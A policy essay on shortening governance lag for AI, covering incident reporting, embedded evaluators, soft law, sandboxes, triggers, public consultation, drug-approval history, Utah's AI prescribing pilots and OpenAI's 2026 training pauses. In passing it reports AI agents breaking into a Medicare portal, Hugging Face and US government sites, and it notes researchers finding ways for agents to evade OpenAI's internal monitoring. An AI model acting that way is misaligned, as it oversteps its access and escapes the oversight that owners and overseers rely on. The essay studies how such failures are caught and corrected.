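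## Can feedback and correction be made faster?

For problems that nobody can foresee, Collingridge advised relying less on forecasts and making decisions that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling explain that a decision is easy to correct if people can discover and fix a mistake quickly, and if the mistake costs them little more than the right choice would have. Collingridge called the cost of fixing a mistake the control cost. If nobody can estimate that cost beforehand, he advised choosing the option with low fixed costs, because people lose less money if they have to abandon it.

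He also looked for signs that a technology would be hard to correct: a long lead time, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialized infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes, the US space shuttle and high-rise flats built from prefabricated systems.

The drawback is that large, inflexible technologies are often cheaper when everything goes to plan. Suppose a utility can build one large power station for $1 billion or ten small ones, one at a time, for $120 million each. If it needs all the electricity it forecast, the small stations cost $200 million more. If it needs only half, it can stop after five and save $400 million. The small stations cost less on average if the chance of needing only half is above one in three.

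By Collingridge's tests, a chatbot's model is easy to correct because a company can replace it in a day, but the data centres it runs in are hard to change because they take years to build and cost billions.

A technology that is easy to correct may still go uncorrected. Browser makers, for example, left their cookie settings alone for years. Collingridge thought that learning by trial and error requires interest groups to share power, "each having a veto". Vetoes protect people whom officials tend to ignore, but they also let any group block a correction. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge never explained how to decide who is affected, or how to make sure those people have any influence.

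### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Reporting rules are meant to shorten the recognition lag by requiring companies to disclose their failures. California's law on the most advanced AI models, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

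The Medicare breach shows roughly how much time such rules could save. OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August but did not write to the Australian agency until 10 September. If it first knew on 12 August, the agency would have heard 26 days sooner under a 72-hour deadline and 14 days sooner under a 15-day deadline. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days between the break-in and its discovery, because both start only when the company finds out.

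Even this comparison overstates how much the two laws would help a victim. They require a report to the state, which helps the victim only if the state passes it on. California's definition of a critical incident also mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a break-in at a statistics portal might not count.

Reporting costs a company little compared with building the model, but a short deadline will make some reports wrong. Anthropic took about two months to decide that its models' break-ins were more than an operational failure. A law can allow for this by requiring a brief first report and a fuller one later. It is harder to deal with the reason a deadline gives companies not to search their old records, since a company that never looks has nothing to report. Anthropic found its first three cases only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look.

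### Evaluators who work inside the company

Feedback could come faster if companies let outsiders help look for problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testing has usually come too late, because companies gave testers only the finished model, shortly before its public release. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while staff are using the model internally. Many also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every system, and testers can't check those by questioning the model.

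In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its own staff. They have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

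METR's first report under this kind of access, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took more than eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and included about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

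An outsider could not have learned this from Anthropic's publications. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version, which METR could read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. One of the company's own indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded more certain than the evidence justified.

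The public still has to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR was able to disclose the removal and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. That is better than silent censorship because readers know how much is missing, but other researchers can't check the reasoning. METR says much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations, which makes a second opinion more valuable.

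In November, OpenAI named four groups of evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them have published detailed terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

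| Evaluator | Company | Size and length | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff, over eleven weeks | Anthropic can remove non-public information |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people, four months | OpenAI can request removals. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
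| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks, starting in December | OpenAI can request removals. Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |

The restriction on internal models matters because the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal. If Transluce finds something similar, the public won't learn of it from Transluce's report. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version, so the finding could still lead to a correction.

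NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. She says employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

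At least one case suggests that deep access can speed up correction. Before these agreements, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it, and learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when their testing began. OpenAI now monitors these runs for all its most capable models, without a law requiring it to.

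Paying for this work is a problem in itself. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, which together is an average of at least $400 million a year. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the contract, but the people who work on it may still want to keep it.

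According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge worried about fields dominated by a few experts. His example was Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist paid by the makers of leaded petrol. Kehoe had excellent access, and for decades almost nobody else had the data to contradict him. AI poses a similar danger, because only a handful of organizations have seen inside an AI company.

### Soft law and its lack of force

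Soft law, meaning standards, codes and guidance that guide conduct without being legally binding, could shorten the decision lag because nobody has to pass a statute. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Gary Marchant recalls discussions fifteen years earlier in which some people insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. By then, the United States still had no binding law specific to nanotechnology. A code of conduct could have been in place for most of that time and revised as people learned more.

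Marchant and a colleague collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for making sure they delivered what they promised. The more effective ones tended to be seen as legitimate and to have some means of indirect enforcement. For example, leading journals publish stem-cell research only if the scientists show that they followed agreed standards. The standards aren't law, but biologists have a strong reason to follow them because publishing in these journals matters so much to their careers.

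Courts and insurers can also help enforce a code. A judge may treat a well-established industry standard as the test of whether a company was careless, and an insurer may refuse to cover a company that ignores it. But Marchant concedes that soft law works best when companies gain from following it, as they do from a standard that lets their products work together. It is much harder to get a company to follow guidance that cuts its profits, such as advice to stop manipulating its users.

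Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, accepts that the most dangerous technologies may need formal rules or even a ban. For the rest, he calls soft law the second-best option, which Americans have to use because Congress rarely passes technology bills. He also points out that under existing law, regulators can still order recalls and injured customers can still sue.

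The strongest recent evidence against relying on voluntary rules comes from the AI companies. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) compares promises with the failures that followed, from the Seoul AI summit of 2024 to a White House accord of September 2026 that its signatories called "morally binding". OpenAI's programme for outside evaluators shows how a company can deliver less than it promised. In September, Altman promised the evaluators "employee-like access", a pledge that nobody outside the company can enforce. Two months later, Transluce said its own access was not comparable to that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but says it doesn't meet the pledge.

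The same example also supports soft law, since evaluators were at work within months of the promise, while Congress had passed nothing comparable. A voluntary scheme can start quickly, and legislators can learn from it what to require, as they did from Britain's voluntary licensing of embryo research, but someone must eventually make it binding.

Kornbluh prefers a statute that sets deadlines for an agency's rules and includes a default rule that takes effect automatically if the agency misses one. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984. It barred companies from burying each group of wastes unless the Environmental Protection Agency set treatment standards for that group by a fixed date. Industry usually gains from delay, but the ban gave it a reason to want the agency to finish. The agency issued its standards for the last group in May 1990, on the day of the final deadline. This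 is a promising way to shorten the years agencies spend writing rules, but Congress still has to agree on the statute and on a default strict enough that companies want to avoid it.

### Sandboxes and laws that expire

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product on a limited number of real customers under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. The regulator learns how the product works before deciding how to treat it. Britain's financial regulator opened a well-known sandbox in 2016. In the first year it received 146 applications and accepted 50, and 41 firms ran tests.

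Economists at the Bank for International Settlements compared firms that had entered this sandbox with similar firms that had not yet entered. After entry, firms raised about 15% more capital, and their chance of raising any rose by about half. This is good evidence that sandboxes help start-ups, probably because investors are reassured by the regulator's attention. It doesn't show that customers were safer, or that the regulator wrote better rules or wrote them sooner. Those are the outcomes that matter for the decision lag, and they are much harder to measure.

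A sandbox is also small by design. Forty-one firms a year may be plenty for payment apps, but supervision on that scale takes a lot of staff time per product. Like any small pilot, a sandbox can miss faults that appear only when most of a population uses a product.

Sunset clauses address the opposite problem, rules that outlive their usefulness, by making a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated and another 17% only once. Some of these rules probably need no update, since a requirement for fire exits may work as well now as it did fifty years ago. But Congress took 38 years to exempt pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause, the 1958 ban on food additives that cause cancer in animals, although the science behind it had changed long before. With a ten-year sunset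 clause, Congress would have had to vote in 1968, 1978 and 1988 to keep the ban.

A sunset clause guarantees that the question of renewing a law comes up again, but not that legislators will decide it well. They might renew the law each time without much thought. In 1998, Congress banned state taxes on internet access for three years to protect a young industry. It kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016, when the industry was no longer young. People who benefit from a temporary rule have good reason to organize before it expires. A sunset clause can also end a protection that people still need, if a divided legislature can't agree to renew it.

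### Rules that tighten when a trigger is reached

Legislators can also decide in advance what will happen if a technology spreads beyond a certain point. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, proposes such triggers for robots controlled by general AI models. Liu also describes three lags, which differ slightly from those used here. The observational lag is the time before officials can reliably see where robots are working and what has changed as a result. The institutional lag is the time officials then take to respond, and the distributive lag is the time before help reaches the workers or regions that lose out.

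Liu sets a useful standard for when a government's response ends the lag. The government must change an enforceable duty, open a formal review, start a funded programme or deliver material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations don't count. By that standard, Australia's acceptance of all 18 recommendations after the Medicare breach did not by itself end the lag.

The paper gives the example of a company that puts mobile robots in its warehouses. The company would report how many hours the robots run, how many hours people spend on each type of task, and who controls the software. A review would begin if robot hours rose by more than 20% within a year while human hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10%. It would also begin if one platform controlled more than half of the automated work in a regional market. Depending on the findings, workers might get advance notice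 of changes and retraining that the company partly pays for, or competition officials might step in.

Job statistics would probably not show this kind of change. If robots take over moving boxes and people keep picking and packing, everyone is still a warehouse worker, and employment figures may not change for years.

Liu says the thresholds are illustrative and unvalidated. They would also be easy to avoid. A company that increased robot hours by 19% a year and cut human hours by 9% a year would never trigger a review, although after three years robot hours would be up 69% and human hours down 25%. A second threshold covering three years would catch this. Liu expects some gaming and recommends data that outsiders can audit, independent checks and regular revision of the thresholds. Liu also recommends lighter duties for small experiments.

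Triggers cost money before they do any good, because someone has to collect the data. Officials could start with rough substitutes, such as company announcements and regional wage figures, but those will sometimes set off a review too late or when none is needed.

The EU AI Act already uses a trigger of this kind, since its strictest duties for general-purpose models depend on how much computation went into training. Such a rule lets people argue about values earlier, when fewer of them have money at stake. Governments did something similar for the ozone layer when they agreed in Vienna on how to negotiate a treaty before they knew whether they would need one. But people still have to agree on what should happen when the trigger is reached, and it is easy to agree to a review whose outcome nobody has specified.

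### Asking the public what the rules should be

AI companies have tried to speed up agreement on values by asking large numbers of people directly. In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, ran an experiment named Collective Constitutional AI. A "constitution" here is a list of principles that the company uses to train a model. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to be roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, proposed 1,127 principles and cast 38,252 votes on them. Software grouped people who voted alike, so the researchers could look for principles that every group supported.

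About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability. But the experiment had little effect on the product people used. Anthropic later said it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution.

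Voting on short statements lets people find points of agreement, but not work through a disagreement. Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", described in *Science* in 2024, is designed to help them do that. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The members then criticize the statement with the best predicted support, and the first model revises it.

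The experiments involved more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and group members' views moved closer together after the discussion. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so a professional might have done better. The groups were also agreeing on statements rather than making decisions, so nobody lost money or a legal right by compromising.

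More recent exercises have been larger or more directly tied to the rules a company uses. In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of asking over 1,000 people around the world to judge how its models should answer difficult prompts. Their views largely matched its Model Spec. Where they differed, the company changed some rules and declined to change others. In March 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of interviews in which Claude asked about 81,000 of its users what they hoped for and feared from AI. Interviewing that many people would once have taken years. But the participants were volunteers who already used Claude, so they were unlikely to include people who avoid AI because they lost their jobs to it.

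Whether a fast consultation is legitimate depends partly on what the extra time in a normal one achieves. A survey can quickly find out what people think now. A random sample of 1,000 people gives a result within about three percentage points, and surveying 80,000 volunteers doesn't correct for missing the people who didn't volunteer. Time is more useful for letting people hear from those who disagree, learn facts and change their minds. The committee that proposed Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research took two years, and Parliament argued for another six before passing a law that has lasted.

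In each of these exercises, the company chose the questions, interpreted the results and kept the right to ignore them. That seems acceptable for decisions the company can quickly reverse if people dislike them, such as how formal a chatbot should be. It is a poor basis for deciding whether chatbots should be teenagers' confidants, because parents and schools would have no way to appeal and many habits would be hard to undo. For decisions that are hard to reverse, a fast consultation can show a legislature where people already agree, which may save some time, but it can't replace the legislature's decision.

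### Policies that a model reads when it runs

Once people agree on a rule, software can sometimes put it into effect quickly. Traditionally, a company that wanted to filter harmful messages asked people to label thousands of examples, then trained a program to imitate their judgements. The rule exists only as a pattern in the trained program, so to change it the company has to collect new labels and retrain the program.

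A newer method is to give a language model a policy written in ordinary language along with each message. In October 2025 OpenAI released two models for this purpose, called gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download. The model reasons about whether the message violates the policy and gives a verdict with an explanation. Suppose a forum for gamers allows talk of killing characters but bans threats against players. If people start phrasing threats as jokes about characters, a moderator can add a paragraph to the policy, and the model will apply it to the next message.

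This could cut implementation from weeks to minutes, but the model doesn't always apply the policy correctly. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model received several policies at once and passed an item only if it judged every one correctly. The larger safeguard model passed about 46% of the time, compared with about 43% for the company's much bigger GPT-5 model. The test is strict, since a model that judged each policy correctly 86% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 47% of items with five policies. Newer models have probably improved on these results, but even a 99% accurate filter would make a million mistakes a day on a service with 100 million daily messages.

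OpenAI says that a traditional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than the new method, especially on complicated risks. The new method also takes a lot of computing power, because the model has to reason about every message. OpenAI said in 2025 that this kind of checking had used as much as 16% of all the computing power in some of its launches. A sensible compromise is to use a written policy in the first weeks after a new problem appears, then train a less computationally demanding classifier once people have settled on the rule and collected examples.

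The same approach can change how a chatbot behaves, since it receives standing instructions before every conversation. OpenAI used this approach to reduce GPT-4o's flattery within hours, but still had to withdraw the model because a few sentences of instruction could only partly suppress a tendency it had acquired in training. Users may also get a model to ignore its instructions, and anyone running a downloadable model can delete the policy.

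If a company can tighten a rule in minutes, it can also loosen it in minutes. Someone at the company could weaken a protection for teenagers to improve the weekend's figures, and parents would have no way of knowing. Regulators could require companies to keep a dated public record of such changes, which would cost very little and give outside evaluators something to check.

### The delay that remains

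Suppose all these methods are in place and a chatbot starts giving dangerous advice about medicines. Users or evaluators might notice within a week. The company would have to report the problem within three days and could change the written policy in another day. If the company agrees that the advice is wrong, the whole correction would take eleven days.

If the company disagrees, or the correction would cost it money, someone has to make it act. Kornbluh describes a framework from Senator Mark Kelly that would give American agencies six months to publish safety standards, compared with the 93 months an average workplace standard takes. Even then, the decision would account for about 94% of the total delay, not counting the time Congress needs to pass the framework. This share grows as reporting and software improve.

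For harm that develops slowly, however, recognition remains the longest lag. No reporting deadline would have revealed in 1931 that asbestos caused mesothelioma, because there was no incident to report. If chatbots gradually make teenagers lonelier, evaluators inside the company may find early signs in its data, but they can't observe in six weeks how a child turns out after ten years. For cars, power stations and other physical products, implementation may still take longest, because a fix can mean replacing millions of airbags rather than editing a document.

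For visible harm from AI that companies run on their own servers, the decision lag is the longest. Triggers and default rules can shorten it because people settle some of the argument in advance. But they work only for disputes that somebody foresaw, and Collingridge wanted corrections to be easy to make because he thought people would fail to foresee the most important disputes.

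## Can deployment be held back until values catch up?

If people can't decide any faster, they can delay the technology. Governments already do this with medicines. In most rich countries, a company has to persuade a regulator that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, and patients go without the drug in the meantime.

### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in October 1957. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. By the time the company withdrew it in November 1961, it had caused severe malformations in about 10,000 children around the world, many of whom died soon after birth.

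The United States mostly escaped the thalidomide disaster because of one official. Since 1938 companies had needed to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it after 60 days if the agency raised no objection. Frances Kelsey, who received the thalidomide application in September 1960, kept sending it back as incomplete. She was worried about nerve damage in adults and did not know that the drug caused birth defects. She was still asking for more data fourteen months later, when news of the birth defects came from Germany. Meanwhile, the American manufacturer had given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets to try on patients, and the FDA later counted 17 affected births.

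Newspapers reported Kelsey's story in July 1962, and by October Congress had passed a drug bill that had been stuck for months. The law ended approval by default and required companies to prove in controlled trials that their drugs worked. The trial requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative.

Companies now test a drug on people in three phases before they apply to sell it. The figures are the FDA's.

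| Phase | Participants | Usual length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: safety and dose | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2: first evidence that it works | Up to several hundred | Several months to two years | About 33% |
| 3: benefits and side effects | 300 to 3,000 | One to four years | 25–30% |

Together these shares imply that about 6% of the drugs that enter trials get through all three phases. Drugs approved between 2010 and 2020 typically took about eight years to go from the first human trial to approval. The FDA's review usually takes a year or less of that.

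Even eight years of testing misses some harms. A side effect that appears in none of 3,000 participants could still affect as many as one patient in 1,000. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a long trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

### The drug lag

Critics of the 1962 law say that it kills people by delaying good drugs. William Wardell, a doctor who popularized the term "drug lag" in the 1970s, showed that many drugs reached patients in Britain years before they reached patients in the United States. He estimated that one of them, the heart drug practolol, could have saved 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol also damaged the eyes and abdominal lining of some patients, and its maker took it off general sale in Britain in the mid-1970s. In 1981 the United States approved a similar drug without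 those effects for heart-attack patients. The delay protected Americans from practolol's side effects, but many people probably died because of it.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 drug law had done more harm than good, because the number of new drugs had fallen from more than 40 a year before it to about 16 a year afterwards. But the law can explain only part of the fall, since drug research also became less productive in Britain in the 1960s, though the decline was smaller. Some of the missing drugs were also no loss. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products approved before 1962, it found that more than 1,000 didn't work.

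Better evidence comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs that later proved unsafe had taken at most 56,000. Other researchers found that drugs approved just before a review deadline had more safety problems later, so rushing also does harm. But the trials were as long as before, and much of the time saved came from shortening a queue, which a government can do without accepting weaker evidence.

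Shortening trials means accepting more mistakes, and how many to accept is a question of values. In the 1980s people with AIDS protested that they would rather risk an unproven drug than die waiting for a proven one. In 1992 the FDA began to approve some drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, if the company promised to confirm the benefit later. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed the harm to patients from approving an ineffective drug against the harm from rejecting an effective one. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does nothing. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they calculated that roughly 25% would be better.

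The promised follow-up is the weak part of early approval, because a drug's maker has less reason to hurry once the drug is on sale. In 2022 government inspectors found that companies had not finished the confirming trials for 104 of 278 such approvals, and that 35 of the 104 were overdue.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

Staged release widens access to a technology in steps, with a check before each one. Utah is trying this with AI that prescribes medicines. A state office can suspend particular state rules for a company for twelve months. The Utah Department of Commerce says it will use the resulting data to decide whether to change the law permanently.

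Nolla Health's pilot began on 5 October 2026. Adults with mild or moderate acne pay $4.99 for a subscription and upload photographs of their faces, and the system chooses from a preapproved list of topical treatments. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before it goes out. For about the next 500, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the system prescribes by itself and doctors review its decisions afterwards. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) adds that doctors do these reviews daily, and that in the last stage they check only a weekly sample.

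Each stage needs a pass mark set in advance as well as a number of patients, because the company can reach its hundredth patient whether or not the first 99 got the right cream. Another Utah pilot, in which a company called Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions, has two pass marks. Doctors must agree with more than 98% of the system's first 250 decisions, and then with more than 99% of the next 1,000. The first pass mark is reasonably informative, because a system that doctors agree with 99% of the time would meet it about nine times in ten, while one at 97% would meet it only about one time in eight.

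Other systems still fall short of that standard. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports five-month results from the state's first such pilot, in which a company called Doctronic renews prescriptions for common conditions. Of every 1,000 requests, the system proposed to renew 720, and in about 65 of those the doctor wanted more information first. It passed the other 280 to a doctor, unnecessarily in about 87 cases. The comparison with Legion is rough, since asking for a blood test is a milder disagreement than calling a prescription dangerous.

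Agreement between doctors and the AI is also a poor measure of safety. A busy doctor who sees the AI's answer first may just accept it, so some doctors should decide each case without seeing it. Evaluators should also record how often two doctors disagree, since the AI can't be expected to agree with doctors more often than they agree with each other. Serious mistakes need a separate count. If one prescription in 100 were dangerous, there would still be a 37% chance that none would appear among the first 100 patients. Even after 600 patients with no dangerous prescriptions, the true rate could be as high as one in 200.

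The last stage needs the most thought, because by then the system may have many more patients. Suppose it writes 500 prescriptions a week, one of them dangerous, and doctors check 20. They would take 25 weeks on average to find a dangerous one, and by then 25 patients would have received one. Asking patients how they are would probably catch problems sooner. Nolla checks in with its patients every week. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report complaints and any harm "of which Participant becomes aware", but the company may not learn of many problems unless it asks its patients.

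Holding back deployment also requires someone willing to stop it. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, which they had heard about only after it was agreed. The state refused the next day. Officials answered in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and that they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. That was a fair answer for the first phase, but it will be less convincing in the second, when the company will check 10% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

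The state seems to have learned from the dispute. It says members of the board helped to develop the Nolla pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids Nolla to use its terms of service to escape liability for harm, whereas Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, found Doctronic's contract unclear about who is accountable. Mello also worries that companies will change a system substantially once people have accepted it. Nolla already hopes to treat patients from the age of 13 and is exploring birth control. A pass for treating acne in adults is little evidence about either use, so each extension should start again at the first stage.

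Utah can suspend only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission before the pilot began.

### The call for a pause in 2023

The best-known attempt to hold back the most powerful AI models was an open letter of March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The letter called on all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and to use the time to agree on shared safety rules. It also called on governments to impose a pause if developers would not stop. More than 30,000 people signed it.

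No major developer announced a pause and no government imposed one. Elon Musk, one of the signatories, launched a new AI company that July. The letter still helped bring the subject into ordinary politics, and within eight months the White House had obtained voluntary safety promises from leading companies and Britain had hosted the first international summit on AI safety. But a six-month pause would probably have been too short for what the signatories wanted. European standards bodies need at least three years just to draft a standard that supports a product-safety law.

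### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Three years later, a leading company, OpenAI, did stop some of its training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, gives two reasons. The company's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and early evidence suggested that a coming model, Astra, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the level OpenAI calls "Critical". OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold while it studied smaller runs.

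OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems more strictly from the internet and to extend its monitoring. If the monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

A second pause began on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company expected to pause again.

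OpenAI says the pauses were very expensive and delayed its research. They also came at a bad time commercially. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, when Anthropic had earned more than $11.5 billion. Companies also faced political pressure to slow down. TechSpot reports that about a week before the August announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against those that didn't.

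It is hard to know how much restraint OpenAI showed, because the company itself decided what to pause, when it had done enough and what to tell the public. Some readers quoted by Liu suspected the pause was marketing or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and an outsider would struggle to tell either from a genuine safety pause. The monitoring system is better evidence of restraint than the pause, because evaluators working inside the company can check whether it exists and try to evade it.

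The pauses also didn't keep Astra off the market for long, and by November the public could use a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that both models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. OpenAI had spent a few weeks on engineering problems that its own staff could solve. Such work is worth doing, but no legislature can decide in two weeks who should have access to such a model.

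### Releasing a model to a few people first

Companies have also held back finished models. In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and looked for misuse of each before releasing the next. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, only to selected organizations, which could then start fixing their systems before criminals had anything as capable.

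The second plan has a clearer purpose, and people can measure its success by counting the serious flaws that early users fixed. But the head start ends when someone else releases an equally capable model, whether or not the repairs are finished.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The largest AI companies have published safety frameworks that specify which safeguards a model needs once it can do certain dangerous things. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability in an area such as cyberattacks needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, which is why the evidence about Astra affected training.

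OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risk has changed, to disclose the adjustment publicly, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework but did not say whether it would keep this clause.

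Anthropic had promised not to train more dangerous models unless it had suitable safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Time* reported that it would still delay development if it judged both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Google DeepMind likewise says in its framework that its recommended protections are useful to society only if other developers adopt them too.

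A sensible argument for these clauses is that withholding a dangerous ability prevents less harm when anyone can already get it from another company. But a second supplier can still make things worse, for instance by being cheaper or easier to misuse, and each company judges for itself whether its rival's safeguards are comparable. The clauses also make the most careful companies' standards depend partly on those of the least careful company.

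### Why competitors find it hard to stop

Even companies that would all prefer a joint pause may not start one. Suppose two companies each assign a value of 8 to both pausing, 7 to racing while the other pauses, 4 to both racing, and 2 to pausing alone. If q is the chance that the other company pauses, pausing is worth 8q + 2(1 − q) and racing is worth 7q + 4(1 − q), so pausing is better only when q is above two-thirds. Each company therefore needs good evidence that the other will pause, and a blog post may not be enough. Evaluators with access to both companies could provide some of that evidence.

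The companies may not agree that a pause is necessary. When OpenAI slowed down in August, Anthropic said it did not need to, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By late September the heads of both companies had called for a slowdown.

Governments have the same problem. In September 2026 President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about the dangers of AI. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there, as Condon reports. A country that thinks it is ahead will want strong assurances before it slows down, and one that thinks it is behind may suspect that a pause is meant to keep it there.

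Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit how long deployment can be held back. The best of them come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading closed models. If the companies with the leading models hold back an ability and open-weight developers carry on, people will be able to download something similar within months. That is enough time to repair a good deal of software, but not to agree on a law like the EU's AI Act, which took 37 months.

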